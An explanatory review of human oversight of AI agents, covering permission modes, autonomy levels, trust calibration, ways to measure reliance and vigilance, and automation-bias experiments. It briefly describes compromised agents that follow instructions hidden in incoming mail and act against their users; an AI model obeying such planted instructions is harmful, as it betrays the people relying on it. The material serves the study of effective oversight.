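# Automation Bias, Source Credibility and Anthropomorphism in Human Oversight of AI Agents

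## What overseeing an AI agent involves

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending email. Human oversight of an agent means that a person monitors what it does and can refuse, correct or stop its actions. Anyone who uses an agent has to decide how much it may do unchecked and how closely to watch it. According to a common account, three influences lead people to let agents do too much unchecked and to watch them too loosely. The first is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence and to search less for contrary information. The second is source credibility, meaning how expert and honest the agent seems. The third is anthropomorphic cues, which are features that suggest a human, such as a name or a warm tone.

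Software engineers were the first to use agents at scale, so much of what researchers know about supervising them comes from coding.

### From answering to acting

The definition of an agent given above follows *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The field has no agreed definition, but most proposals resemble one that Anthropic cites from the programmer Simon Willison, in which an agent is a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a ...". *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agent security, describes this loop. A language model plans a step and calls a tool. The system stores the tool's output, such as a web page or an error message, in its memory, and the model uses that memory to plan the next step. The loop repeats until the system reaches the goal.

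Suppose someone returns from leave and asks a mail agent to clear their inbox. A chatbot that only answers could draft replies, but the person would have to copy each one into an email and send it. The agent opens the messages and sends replies itself, and it can also file and delete messages. The person can catch a chatbot's mistake by reading the draft before sending it, but the agent may have already emailed a mistake to a client by the time the person sees it.

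In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) also exclude tools that only autocomplete code from what they count as agents, and they stress that users of agents must assess actions as well as outputs. An agent can produce a good-looking result in a harmful way. For example, an inbox may be empty because the agent answered every email, or because it deleted forty unread invoices.

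### Ways to supervise

The most literal form of supervision is the permission prompt, a request that the user approve or refuse one action before the agent takes it. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, its coding agent, Claude Code, reads files freely in manual mode but stops for approval before most actions that edit a file, run a command or reach the network. The equivalent for the mail agent would be a prompt showing each reply before the agent sends it. The user sees the consequential steps but has to answer many prompts. Standing permissions reduce the number, but a user who clicks "don't ask again" approves later commands without seeing them.

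When a user approves a plan, the agent lists its proposed steps before starting work, the user accepts or changes the list, and the agent then works through it. This one decision can replace dozens of later ones. But a plan only describes what the agent is going to attempt. *Waypoint* (2026), which presents a planning tool for coding agents, points out that a list of steps does not show which of them rest on guesses about the code. Similarly, the step "Reply to the landlord about the lease" looks fine on a list because any mistake will be in the reply itself.

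A user can also let the agent run and interrupt when something looks wrong. This works only if someone is watching and the display shows problems in time. Watching also reduces the benefit of delegating. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of permission decisions among software practitioners, one practitioner said that following an agent too closely turns the user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

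Or the user can wait and review the result. This takes the least attention while the agent works, and it suits mistakes that somebody can undo. The user can usually restore a deleted message from the bin, but can't take back one the agent has sent to a client.

In practice people combine these. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, and sorted their oversight work into co-planning, real-time monitoring, review afterwards and what they call "a priori control". A priori control means setting limits before giving the agent any task, for instance by connecting the mail agent through an account without permission to delete. It is easy to overlook as supervision because it works without anyone watching.

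A second model can now also check an agent's actions in the user's place. In August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans stopped asking the user about each action by default, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced. Instead, a classifier model checks actions and blocks those it rates as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the documentation for its coding agent Codex, describes an optional reviewer agent with a similar job. These modes are forms of auto-approve, a setting under which the agent acts without asking the user about each action. Claude Code's bypass mode, which drops almost all checks, is another. Modes with a reviewing model and bypass mode carry very different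 risks, but in both the user stops seeing most of the individual decisions.

A person can use any of these forms of oversight without really checking anything. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, describes much human approval as "a checkpoint, not a comprehension requirement", since somebody who understands nothing about an action can still approve it. Lumbroso adds that a one-word approval can equally follow real deliberation, so a log of clicks doesn't show which approvals were considered. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, therefore distinguish three things: whether users feel attentive (perceived oversight), whether they behave as if they were checking (behavioural oversight), and whether their checks could actually reveal a fault (effective oversight). Effective oversight requires users to recognise when something deserves a closer look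 and then examine it. They don't have to look at everything, which the paper regards as unnecessary and burdensome with a capable agent.

### Latitude

Latitude is how much an agent may do without a person's approval, and how long it may run before someone checks. The closest term in the research literature is autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and grades it in five levels by the user's role. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the work with the agent, and a consultant gives feedback while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. An observer can read a log of the agent's activity and switch it off.

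Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design choice, separate from its capability. A very capable agent can have little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step. They also distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, which depends on the tools an agent has. A program that runs all day in the background with nobody watching, but can only call a calculator, has a lot of autonomy but little agency.

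To measure an agent's latitude, it helps to divide it into parts that leave a record. One part is which actions need approval, which can be found in settings files and permission logs. Another is what the agent can reach. OpenAI's documentation for Codex separates the two. A sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces, limits what Codex can technically do, and an approval policy sets when it must ask. In one configuration, Codex never asks for approval but can only read files. Counting approval prompts alone can therefore be misleading. A mail agent that never asks but can only attach labels would seem to have more latitude than one that can send and delete mail but asks before deleting, even though in practice it has less.

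The remaining part is running time, which Anthropic's usage study measures in Claude Code from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The company calls this an imperfect proxy. A faster model has shorter runs on the same job even though nobody has restricted it further, while more ambitious tasks make runs longer.

None of these measurements shows why an agent has as much latitude as it does. According to Anthropic, the model, the user and the product together determine an agent's autonomy in use. The model may stop to ask a question. The user may switch modes, or may never open the settings, which leaves the choice to the vendor. If a coding agent stopped asking for approval in August 2026 because the default changed, its user may trust it no more than in July.

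### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is the usual explanation for the latitude people give an AI agent. The standard work on trust, *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), predates today's agents and reviews research on autopilots, industrial controllers and similar machinery. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine or a person, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something.

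Reliance means accepting the agent's output or letting it act. Lee and See write that "Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". In their model, beliefs about a machine influence trust, trust influences the intention to rely on it, and circumstances limit whether the person acts on that intention. Workload and confidence in one's own ability to do the job by hand also matter. An observer who inferred trust from behaviour could therefore be wrong. The owner of the inbox might distrust the mail agent but let it send everything anyway, because there are four hundred messages and a meeting at ten. Another owner might trust it completely but still read every draft because the firm's rules require it.

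People can trust a system too little as well as too much, so more trust is not necessarily a fault. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. On their graph of trust against capability, calibrated trust lies on the diagonal. Overtrust lies above it and leads to misuse. Their examples are pilots who failed to take over as an autopilot flew an Airbus A320 into a crash, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Distrust lies below the diagonal and leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

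Calibration has two refinements that matter for agents, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. It is poor if a large change in what the system can do barely changes a person's trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right part of the system at the right moment. The mail agent may be excellent at sorting newsletters and unreliable with contract dates, so an owner with a single overall level of trust will be wrong about one of them. Specificity in time is even harder to achieve. A month of well-sorted mail is good evidence of the agent's ordinary performance, but very weak evidence about whether a message that arrived this morning contains hidden instructions. If the agent follows those instructions, it becomes a compromised agent, one whose information, memory or tools an outsider has tampered with so that it works against its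 user. The owner will still trust it as much as the day before, when that trust was reasonable.

Overtrust also differs from overreliance, which is accepting an agent's output or action when it is wrong. A missed error doesn't prove that the person trusted the agent too much. Someone who correctly believes that the mail agent gets 99 out of 100 replies right, and so reads none of them, has calibrated trust but will still let the wrong reply go out. Whether reading none of them is a mistake depends on how much harm the wrong reply could do and how long it would take to read the others.

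### The account and its separate claims

Before reporting an experiment in which people worked with compromised agents, Li and colleagues summarize the common account of how AI agents lower users' guard. They present it as settled psychology. In this account, an agent reduces the user's mental effort by taking over demanding work, and this convenience fosters automation bias. Its fluent, confident output makes it credible as a source, so its suggestions persuade even when they are malicious. Its conversational style leads users to see it as humanlike and to apply social rules of trust to it without meaning to. The idea that people treat computers as social actors was already current when Lee and See wrote. Li and colleagues add that people who delegate a task think about whether it is done, rather than whether it is safe, as they would when opening unsolicited mail.

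That gets as far as a trusting user. To reach a conclusion about oversight, the account needs two more steps, one from trust to latitude and one from trust to vigilance. Written out in full, it makes six claims:

1. Delegating work to an agent saves effort, and people who save effort this way check less.
2. Fluent, confident output makes an agent seem more expert and more honest.
3. A conversational, humanlike style leads people to extend social trust to it.
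4. These influences combine to lower the user's guard.
5. People who trust an agent more give it more latitude.
6. People who trust an agent more are less likely to notice when it does something wrong.

These are separate empirical claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for another. People might check less because checking is no longer worth the effort, with no bias involved. The owner of the inbox may thank the mail agent, think of it as a colleague, and still refuse to let it send anything they haven't read. The claim that the influences combine is ambiguous. Their effects might add up, or one influence might cause nearly all of the effect while the others occur alongside it. We could tell only from a study that varies them separately.

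Besides trust, default settings, deadlines and employers' rules could explain why people give an agent more latitude. Anthropic interprets its usage data as suggesting that trust builds gradually, but acknowledges that some of the pattern may come from users adjusting the product's default settings to their preferences.

The claim about noticing is probably the hardest to pin down, because trust could lead to a missed error in two ways. A trusting owner might give the mail agent so much latitude that the owner never sees the bad email before it goes. Or the email might appear with an approve button under it, and the owner might read it less carefully than a sceptic would. Adding an approval prompt would address the first problem but not the second, which occurs even with a prompt. Noticing an error can also lower trust. Someone who catches the agent forwarding a confidential file will trust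 it less, so people who noticed would report low trust on a questionnaire given afterwards, even if their earlier trust had no effect on whether they noticed.

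## How trust, reliance and vigilance are measured

Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually have to ask people about it, whereas they can observe reliance directly. Vigilance is harder to study than either because inattention often shows only when something goes wrong. Most of the methods come from experiments in which a person gets advice from a human or a machine and then makes a decision, and few involve agents that act.

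### Rating scales

The most common way to measure trust is to have people use a system, or read about one, and then rate their agreement with a list of statements. For example, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, gave participants the statement "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy." In the review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, 24 of 33 studies measured trust mainly by self-report. Ratings are easy to collect and are the most direct way to measure the attitude itself.

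One way researchers check whether a scale measures trust is to see if scores change when they should. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), McGrath and colleagues tested the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale on scenarios describing AI applications. Scores were higher for applications that performed well or showed integrity. The researchers also expected higher scores from people who generally trust machines, but the evidence for this was mixed. According to the review *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a three-item version of the scale predicts people's intention to rely on a system, which may differ from their actual reliance.

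Researchers can also check a scale's structure. Designers sort their questions into dimensions of trust, and a new group's answers should cluster in the same way. Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Reliable Are AI User Studies?*, tried this with 122 Americans while preparing a study of chatbots. The Human-Computer Trust Scale has four dimensions, but they found only three in the answers. A widely cited scale of AI literacy did so badly that they dropped it. They call on researchers to develop validated scales together and to publish failed validations too. A pilot this small can't discredit a scale by itself. But many researchers write their own questions or borrow them from fields outside AI, and those questions have often never been tested this way.

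Many questionnaires also mix trust as an attitude with trust as an intention, as *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out. This problem matters especially for agents. Agreeing with "I would let this agent handle my email" is close to stating how much latitude one would give the agent. If a researcher counted that answer as trust and then found that trusting people gave the agent more latitude, the correlation would partly be between two measures of the same thing.

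### Weight of advice

To measure reliance, researchers often use what psychologists call a judge-advisor task. The participant makes an estimate, sees someone else's, and then gives a final answer. Weight of advice is the fraction of the distance to the advice that the participant moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In an example from *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, a person first guesses that the flight from Paris to Amsterdam covers 400 km. They are then advised that it is 500 km, and they settle on 450 km. The weight of advice is (450 − 400) / (500 − 400) = 0.5. Ignoring the advice would give 0, and adopting it completely would give 1.

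Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) report in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* that studies typically find an average weight on advice of about 0.3, meaning that people on average move 30% of the way from their own estimate to the recommendation. Different behaviour can produce the same average. One person might move 30% of the way every time, while another chooses which advice to accept, ignoring seven recommendations in ten and adopting the other three outright. To study each person separately, the researchers had 89 people make a long series of estimates about the proportion of blue and orange on a screen. They found that most people averaged their own estimate with the recommendation.

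The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. When the two are very close, a trivial adjustment can look like complete reliance on the advice. For example, a person who moves from 400 km to 401 km after advice of 401 km scores 1. In one of its analyses, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) drops every round in which the advice and the first estimate differ by less than five units, and limits the remaining values to between 0 and 1.

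A more basic limitation is that the formula doesn't include the right answer, so the weight of advice measures reliance but not overreliance. It is 0.5 whether the flight covers 400 km or 500 km, even though moving to 450 made the estimate worse in the first case and the person should have moved further in the second.

### When agreement is a mistake

The same problem arises with yes-or-no decisions. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines two common measures. The agreement fraction is the share of a person's decisions that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. The switch fraction is more informative because people who agree with an AI may have reached the same answer on their own.

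Neither shows overreliance, which occurs only when the AI is wrong. Suppose the owner of an inbox accepts 90 of a mail agent's 100 suggested replies. If the ten rejected replies were the only bad ones, there was no overreliance. If all 100 were good, the owner relied on the agent too little. If 20 were bad, the owner accepted at least ten bad replies. The agreement fraction is 90% in all three cases.

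Schemmer and colleagues deal with this by scoring right and wrong advice separately. They use only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's:

- Relative AI reliance covers cases where the person started out wrong and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers cases where the person started out right and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept their own answer.

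Someone who judged advice perfectly would score 100% on both AI reliance and self-reliance. Someone who always followed the AI's advice would score 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and someone who never followed it would score the reverse.

The researchers tested the measures on 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI adviser was a simple text classifier that was right 86% of the time overall, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. Some participants also saw which words had influenced the classifier. This explanation raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, while relative self-reliance hardly changed (72% without it and 69% with it). Average trust ratings were almost identical in the two groups, so a study that used only a questionnaire would have missed the effect.

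Schemmer and colleagues take the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. That is doubtful, because participants switched about equally often whether the AI was right or wrong. Without explanations, they gave up a right answer for wrong advice in 28% of cases, and a wrong answer for right advice in 30%. People who couldn't tell right advice from wrong, and who mostly preferred their own first answer, would have produced the same numbers.

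Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people who must commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice may rely on it less than they otherwise would. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used a procedure of this kind. The procedure can also differ from how people use agents, since someone who asks an agent to clear an inbox usually hasn't drafted all the replies beforehand.

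Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that conversations with language models rarely have one clear decision point. A user may accept a chatbot's argument but reject its recommendation, or keep two paragraphs of a draft and rewrite the third. The researchers suggest measuring how much of the output remains in the user's final version, and tracking this over a whole conversation.

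### Signal detection

Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their general tendency to say yes or no. Applying it to oversight requires two numbers. The hit rate, often called the catch rate, is the share of harmful actions a reviewer refuses. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions the reviewer refuses.

Take two reviewers who each refuse 20% of an agent's harmful actions. Reviewer A also refuses 20% of the harmless ones, and reviewer B only 1%. To compare them, each rate is converted into a z-score, which is the point on a standard normal curve with that proportion of the curve below it. The z-score of 50% is 0, that of 20% is −0.842, and that of 1% is −2.326. Then:

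sensitivity (d′) = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

response bias (c) = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions refused | 20% | 20% |
| Harmless actions refused | 20% | 1% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | −0.842 + 0.842 = 0 | −0.842 + 2.326 = 1.48 |
| Response bias (c) | ½ × (0.842 + 0.842) = 0.84 | ½ × (0.842 + 2.326) = 1.58 |

A sensitivity of 0 means that reviewer A can't tell harmful actions from harmless ones, and would do just as well by refusing every fifth action without reading it. Reviewer B can tell them apart fairly well. Both have a positive response bias, which here means they lean towards approval, and B leans much more strongly.

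Suppose two reviewers each check the same 1,000 actions, ten of which are harmful, and each stops two of the ten. Reviewer A also blocks 198 harmless actions, while reviewer B blocks about ten. Judged by catch rate alone, they are equally good, and a reviewer who blocked every action would get a perfect score.

The two reviewers also need different help. If B were willing to refuse 20% of harmless actions, as A does, B would catch about 74% of the harmful ones with no improvement in sensitivity. A needs better information about the actions, or more skill in judging them, because becoming more suspicious would only lead A to refuse more harmless actions along with more harmful ones.

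These formulas assume that suspiciousness is normally distributed among both harmful and harmless actions, with equal variance. B's strong tendency to approve is not necessarily a fault if harmful actions are rare and easy to undo.

### Seeded errors

Calculating a hit rate requires knowing which actions were harmful. Experimenters can be sure of this if they plant the errors themselves.

Participants' responses depend a lot on how they are asked. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of how people judge an AI's written reasoning, asked participants to flag errors, say whether they agreed with the verdict, and rate their trust. Recording these separately makes sense because a person can spot a flawed step and still agree with the conclusion. But asking people to flag errors also alerts them that there may be errors to find, a warning that users of a mail agent don't normally get before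 each email.

Participants may be much more careful when half the advice is wrong, as in the hotel-review experiment, than they would be with an agent that fails once in several hundred actions. A single error late in a long task is more realistic, but it gives only one hit or miss per participant. Researchers can then compare groups but can't work out an individual's sensitivity. They also still need to record how participants respond to harmless actions to calculate a false-alarm rate.

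A miss can also have several causes. The person may never have opened the file, may have read it without recognising the problem, or may have noticed something odd and assumed the agent had a reason for it. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend recording how people check an AI's work, for instance which sources they open. That would identify the people who never opened the file, but it wouldn't show whether the others read it.

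### Games and bids with real money

People risk nothing by rating a machine as trustworthy, so some researchers measure trust with games in which players can lose money. In the trust game, a player receives some money and may send part of it to a partner. The experimenter multiplies this amount, usually by three, and the partner decides how much to return. The more the player sends, the more they stand to lose if the partner returns little. Researchers have also run the game with chatbots, including in an experiment across ten countries.

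The amount sent is a choice with real consequences, but it doesn't measure trust alone. A player who is generous or enjoys gambling may send a lot to a partner they don't trust. The game also concerns whether a partner will share, whereas the owner of an inbox mostly worries about whether the agent is competent and whether someone has tampered with it. The game doesn't measure whether the player would notice an error.

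*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) used bids instead, which are closer to a decision about using a tool. The 577 participants watched an AI attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five. They then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price, and participants paid it if they had bid at least that much. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them.

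Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. At the success rates participants had seen, a chance to use the tool would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids fell much less than the tool's apparent value did. But participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so a low bid could reflect doubts about themselves as well as about the AI.

### Do ratings predict behaviour?

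Trust ratings sometimes predict how much people rely on automation. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people who reported more trust in an automated aid followed its advice on manoeuvres more often, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.67 in two groups. Differences in rated trust accounted for roughly 35% to 45% of the variation in compliance. The relationship was much weaker in the hotel-review experiment, where more trusting participants switched to the advised answer slightly more often, whether the advice was right or wrong.

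Other studies found that trust and reliance diverged. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they had little trust in AI because of its made-up facts and weak mathematics, but they relied on it heavily. The study attributes this reliance to social barriers that can keep students from human experts they trust more. Love and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a question-answering bot in which the gap was so large that the researchers named it the "trust reliance paradox".

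In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity after chatting with ChatGPT, with another participant, or with nobody. They rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy than the human adviser, by 0.92 standard deviations, but donations did not differ significantly between the groups. The average donation was £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice.

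The experiment shows that more trust needn't change a decision, but it can't show how closely people followed the advice. When advisers suggested an amount, the chatbot and the human advisers suggested nearly the same one, about £36 on average. The chatbot also affirmed what the participant was inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and a person who follows advice to carry on as planned makes the same decision as one who ignores it.

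### Changing the label or the cues

To find out what causes trust or reliance, researchers change one feature and keep the rest constant. The simplest version is relabelling, in which everyone gets the same advice but some people believe it comes from an AI and others from a human.

In a live conversation, it is difficult to vary only whether advice appears to come from a human or a machine. In *Whom Do We Trust?*, Amiot, Charoy and Dinet (2023) had 48 people answer questions about wilderness survival with an assistant presented either as a chatbot or as a human called Hugo. An experimenter played both roles from the same script. Participants complied with the chatbot's advice 64% of the time and with Hugo's 31% of the time. But the chatbot replied in about two seconds and Hugo in twelve, and Hugo had a smiling photograph and made small typing errors. Any of these differences could have contributed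 to the gap in compliance.

Written advice is easier to control. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) gave people advice on whether to push a stranger to his death in a moral dilemma, and credited it either to ChatGPT or to a moral adviser. The advice had a strong effect, but the label made no significant difference. Even a perfect experiment that changes only the label tests only what people believe about the source. Chatbots also write differently from people. In the donation experiment, the chatbot produced about 525 words per conversation and human advisers about 65.

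Factorial designs vary several features independently. An experimenter could test four versions of a mail agent, with or without a human name and with confident or hesitant wording. Comparing the versions shows the effect of each feature and whether their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) combined warmth with contextualisation, meaning advice fitted to the user's situation. In every version, between 38% and 44% of participants switched from approving an expert's opinion to rejecting it after talking to the AI.

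These designs need a manipulation check, a test of whether participants perceived the feature as intended. For anthropomorphic cues, the check measures perceived anthropomorphism, or how humanlike users judge the system to be. If users judge a named agent no more humanlike than a nameless one, finding no increase in trust is weak evidence about the effect of humanlikeness. In the donation experiment, everyone who talked to the chatbot knew it was a chatbot, but only 64% of those who talked to a person believed they were talking to a person. Maier and colleagues repeated their main analyses with only the believers and got nearly the same results. This is reassuring, but believers and doubters may differ in other ways, so the comparison is no longer fully random.

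### Simulated workplaces and records of real use

A simulated workplace combines these elements in a job-like task. Participants might handle a mock inbox with an agent's help while the experimenters plant a harmful action among the ordinary ones. Li and colleagues built one such platform, HAT-Lab, for their study of compromised agents. Participants have other work to finish, which limits the time they can spend checking the agent, as it would in an office. But the clients and confidential files are imaginary, and participants who know this may take risks they would avoid at work, or look harder for a planted action.

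Logs can record how people behave in real use, including how often they approve an action, interrupt an agent or edit its output. However, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes about chatbot conversations, records show what users say next but mostly not what they believe or later decide. Logs also usually lack labels for which approved actions were harmful, so researchers cannot calculate hit rates or false-alarm rates from them. Users also choose their own settings, so if those who let an agent run longer report fewer problems, they may be better at using it, have easier tasks or be missing the problems.

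### Accepting advice and permitting action

Most of these experiments measure what someone does with an AI's answer. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) distinguishes consulting an AI, where the user keeps the final decision, from delegating to it, where the user lets its output stand. The 240 participants checked grammar, planned travel and answered questions about images, choosing whether to accept a simulated AI's output or act on their own. Their choices depended more on their beliefs about the AI's accuracy than on confidence in their own ability. Delegation is closer to supervising an agent, but each choice still covered one output on one task.

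Permission to act can cover actions the agent hasn't yet proposed. When the owner of an inbox lets the mail agent send replies without asking, the decision applies to next month's messages as well as today's. The owner gives no first estimate or answer, so researchers can't calculate weight of advice or score appropriate reliance. The consequences also depend on things advice experiments leave out, such as which accounts the agent can reach and whether anyone can reverse what it does.

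Researchers also cannot safely infer whether people will let an agent act alone from whether they accept its work, or the reverse. An owner might accept every draft the agent writes, which would count as complete reliance in an advice experiment, and still insist on sending each one personally. Another might rewrite half the drafts they happen to see but let the agent send the rest overnight.

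## Automation bias

The common account is that people check less when an agent takes over demanding work. Psychologists have studied this as automation bias since the 1990s, mostly with systems that alert or advise a person, such as cockpit monitors and diagnostic aids. In nearly all of these experiments, the person still makes the final decision, so the results apply more directly to approving an agent's proposals than to letting it act without approval.

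### Omission and commission

An error of omission happens when someone misses a problem because the automated aid didn't flag it. An error of commission happens when someone follows a wrong recommendation without checking it, or despite information that contradicts it. Suppose a mail agent marks urgent messages and drafts replies. The owner makes an error of omission if they miss a tax deadline because the agent didn't mark the message. They make an error of commission if they approve a drafted reply agreeing to a price of $4,000 while the $5,000 contract is open in another window.

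Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that neither mistake shows automation bias unless the person had access to evidence against the system's output. Evidence counts as accessible if someone with the expertise the role requires could have recognised the contradiction, but not if workload or poor design put it out of practical reach. If an employer gives one person 2,000 drafts to approve in an hour, the resulting errors come from the workload, not from a bias.

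Automation bias is closely related to complacency, in which people detect fewer of a system's malfunctions than they would if they were doing the task by hand. Complacency describes how people monitor a system, while automation bias describes how they make decisions, but the two overlap in errors of omission. For example, an owner who has stopped reading an agent's log is complacent, and will also miss any problem in it that the agent doesn't flag.

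A tired person may overlook a tax deadline in an inbox even without an automated aid. To separate automation bias from simple inattention, researchers need a comparison group that works without the aid.

Justified deference is hard to distinguish from automation bias. A person may accept a system's output because it is more likely to be right than their own judgement, or because checking it would take more effort than it is worth. In either case, they can follow a wrong output, which is an error of commission, without being biased.

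### The flight-simulator experiment

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people who monitored a simulated flight with a computer aid to people who monitored it without one. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), 80 students took part, half of them with the aid. The experimenters told everyone that the instruments were completely reliable, and told the aided group that the computer was highly reliable but not infallible.

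In *Automation*, a report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment, Skitka describes participants using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Over eight sessions of about eight minutes each, 100 events required attention. The aid handled 88 correctly. It gave no instruction on six, and on the other six it gave one that the gauges or the map contradicted.

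Participants with an automated aid missed 41% of the events it did not flag, while participants without the aid missed 3% of the same events, so ordinary inattention cannot be the main cause. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, participants followed it 65% of the time, even though the correct reading was on the same screen.

Yet the aided group did better overall. The table shows the average number of events each group handled correctly. The unaided group never received the wrong instructions, and its figure in that row is the total minus the other rows.

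| Events | With aid | Without aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 on which the aid was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid prevented about eleven mistakes per person and caused about six, because participants obeyed roughly four wrong instructions and missed two events. Skitka and colleagues write in their abstract that the unaided participants outperformed the others. This is true for the events the aid missed, but the aided participants made fewer mistakes in total. Such an aid is worth having only if the mistakes it prevents would do more harm than the ones it causes. In a cockpit, obeying four wrong instructions could easily do more harm than the eleven mistakes the aid prevented.

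On average, participants estimated that the aid gave correct instructions 82% of the time, below the actual rate of about 94%. Errors were more common among people who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges. People can therefore think a system is fairly unreliable and still leave the monitoring to it. The aided group also gained little from watching the gauges less, since they followed the moving target no better than the unaided group and found the session just as difficult.

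These participants were students earning course credit, but professional pilots made similar errors. In a simulated flight that Aviation Today describes, nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, even though the experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said the warning alone was not enough reason to shut an engine down.

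### Attention and trust

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) explains complacency and automation bias mainly through attention. A person with several tasks gives less attention to the one that a machine is handling. While the machine works well, this causes no visible problems, so the person checks the underlying information less and less. When the machine fails, they may be looking elsewhere, or they may look at a reading that contradicts the machine without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey found these effects in experts as well as novices.

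They also attribute both phenomena to overtrust, which is hard to reconcile with participants who underestimated their aid's reliability. A possible explanation is that what people say about a system's reliability can differ from how they divide their attention. Someone may estimate the failure rate at 18% when asked, but look at the gauges only when the aid mentions them.

Divided attention can't fully explain automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review that found the bias in medical tasks such as reading heart traces, even when people had nothing else to do. They also report Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that the bias tends to be stronger when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports the person's analysis. This is concerning for AI agents because a permission prompt always proposes a specific action.

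*Automation bias: a systematic review* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) pooled results from healthcare. Wrong advice from a decision aid raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26% compared with having no aid (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). The increase is relative, so if unaided clinicians got 20% of cases wrong, those given wrong advice would get about 25% wrong. The estimate is much smaller than the flight-simulator results might suggest, and it predates language models.

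### Experiments with modern AI

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) that found some of the largest automation bias effects. Twenty-seven radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms classified correctly from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers.

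In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases, with the option of consulting recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those with error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only half of the group's recommendations contained errors, so the loss on those cases was presumably about twice as large.

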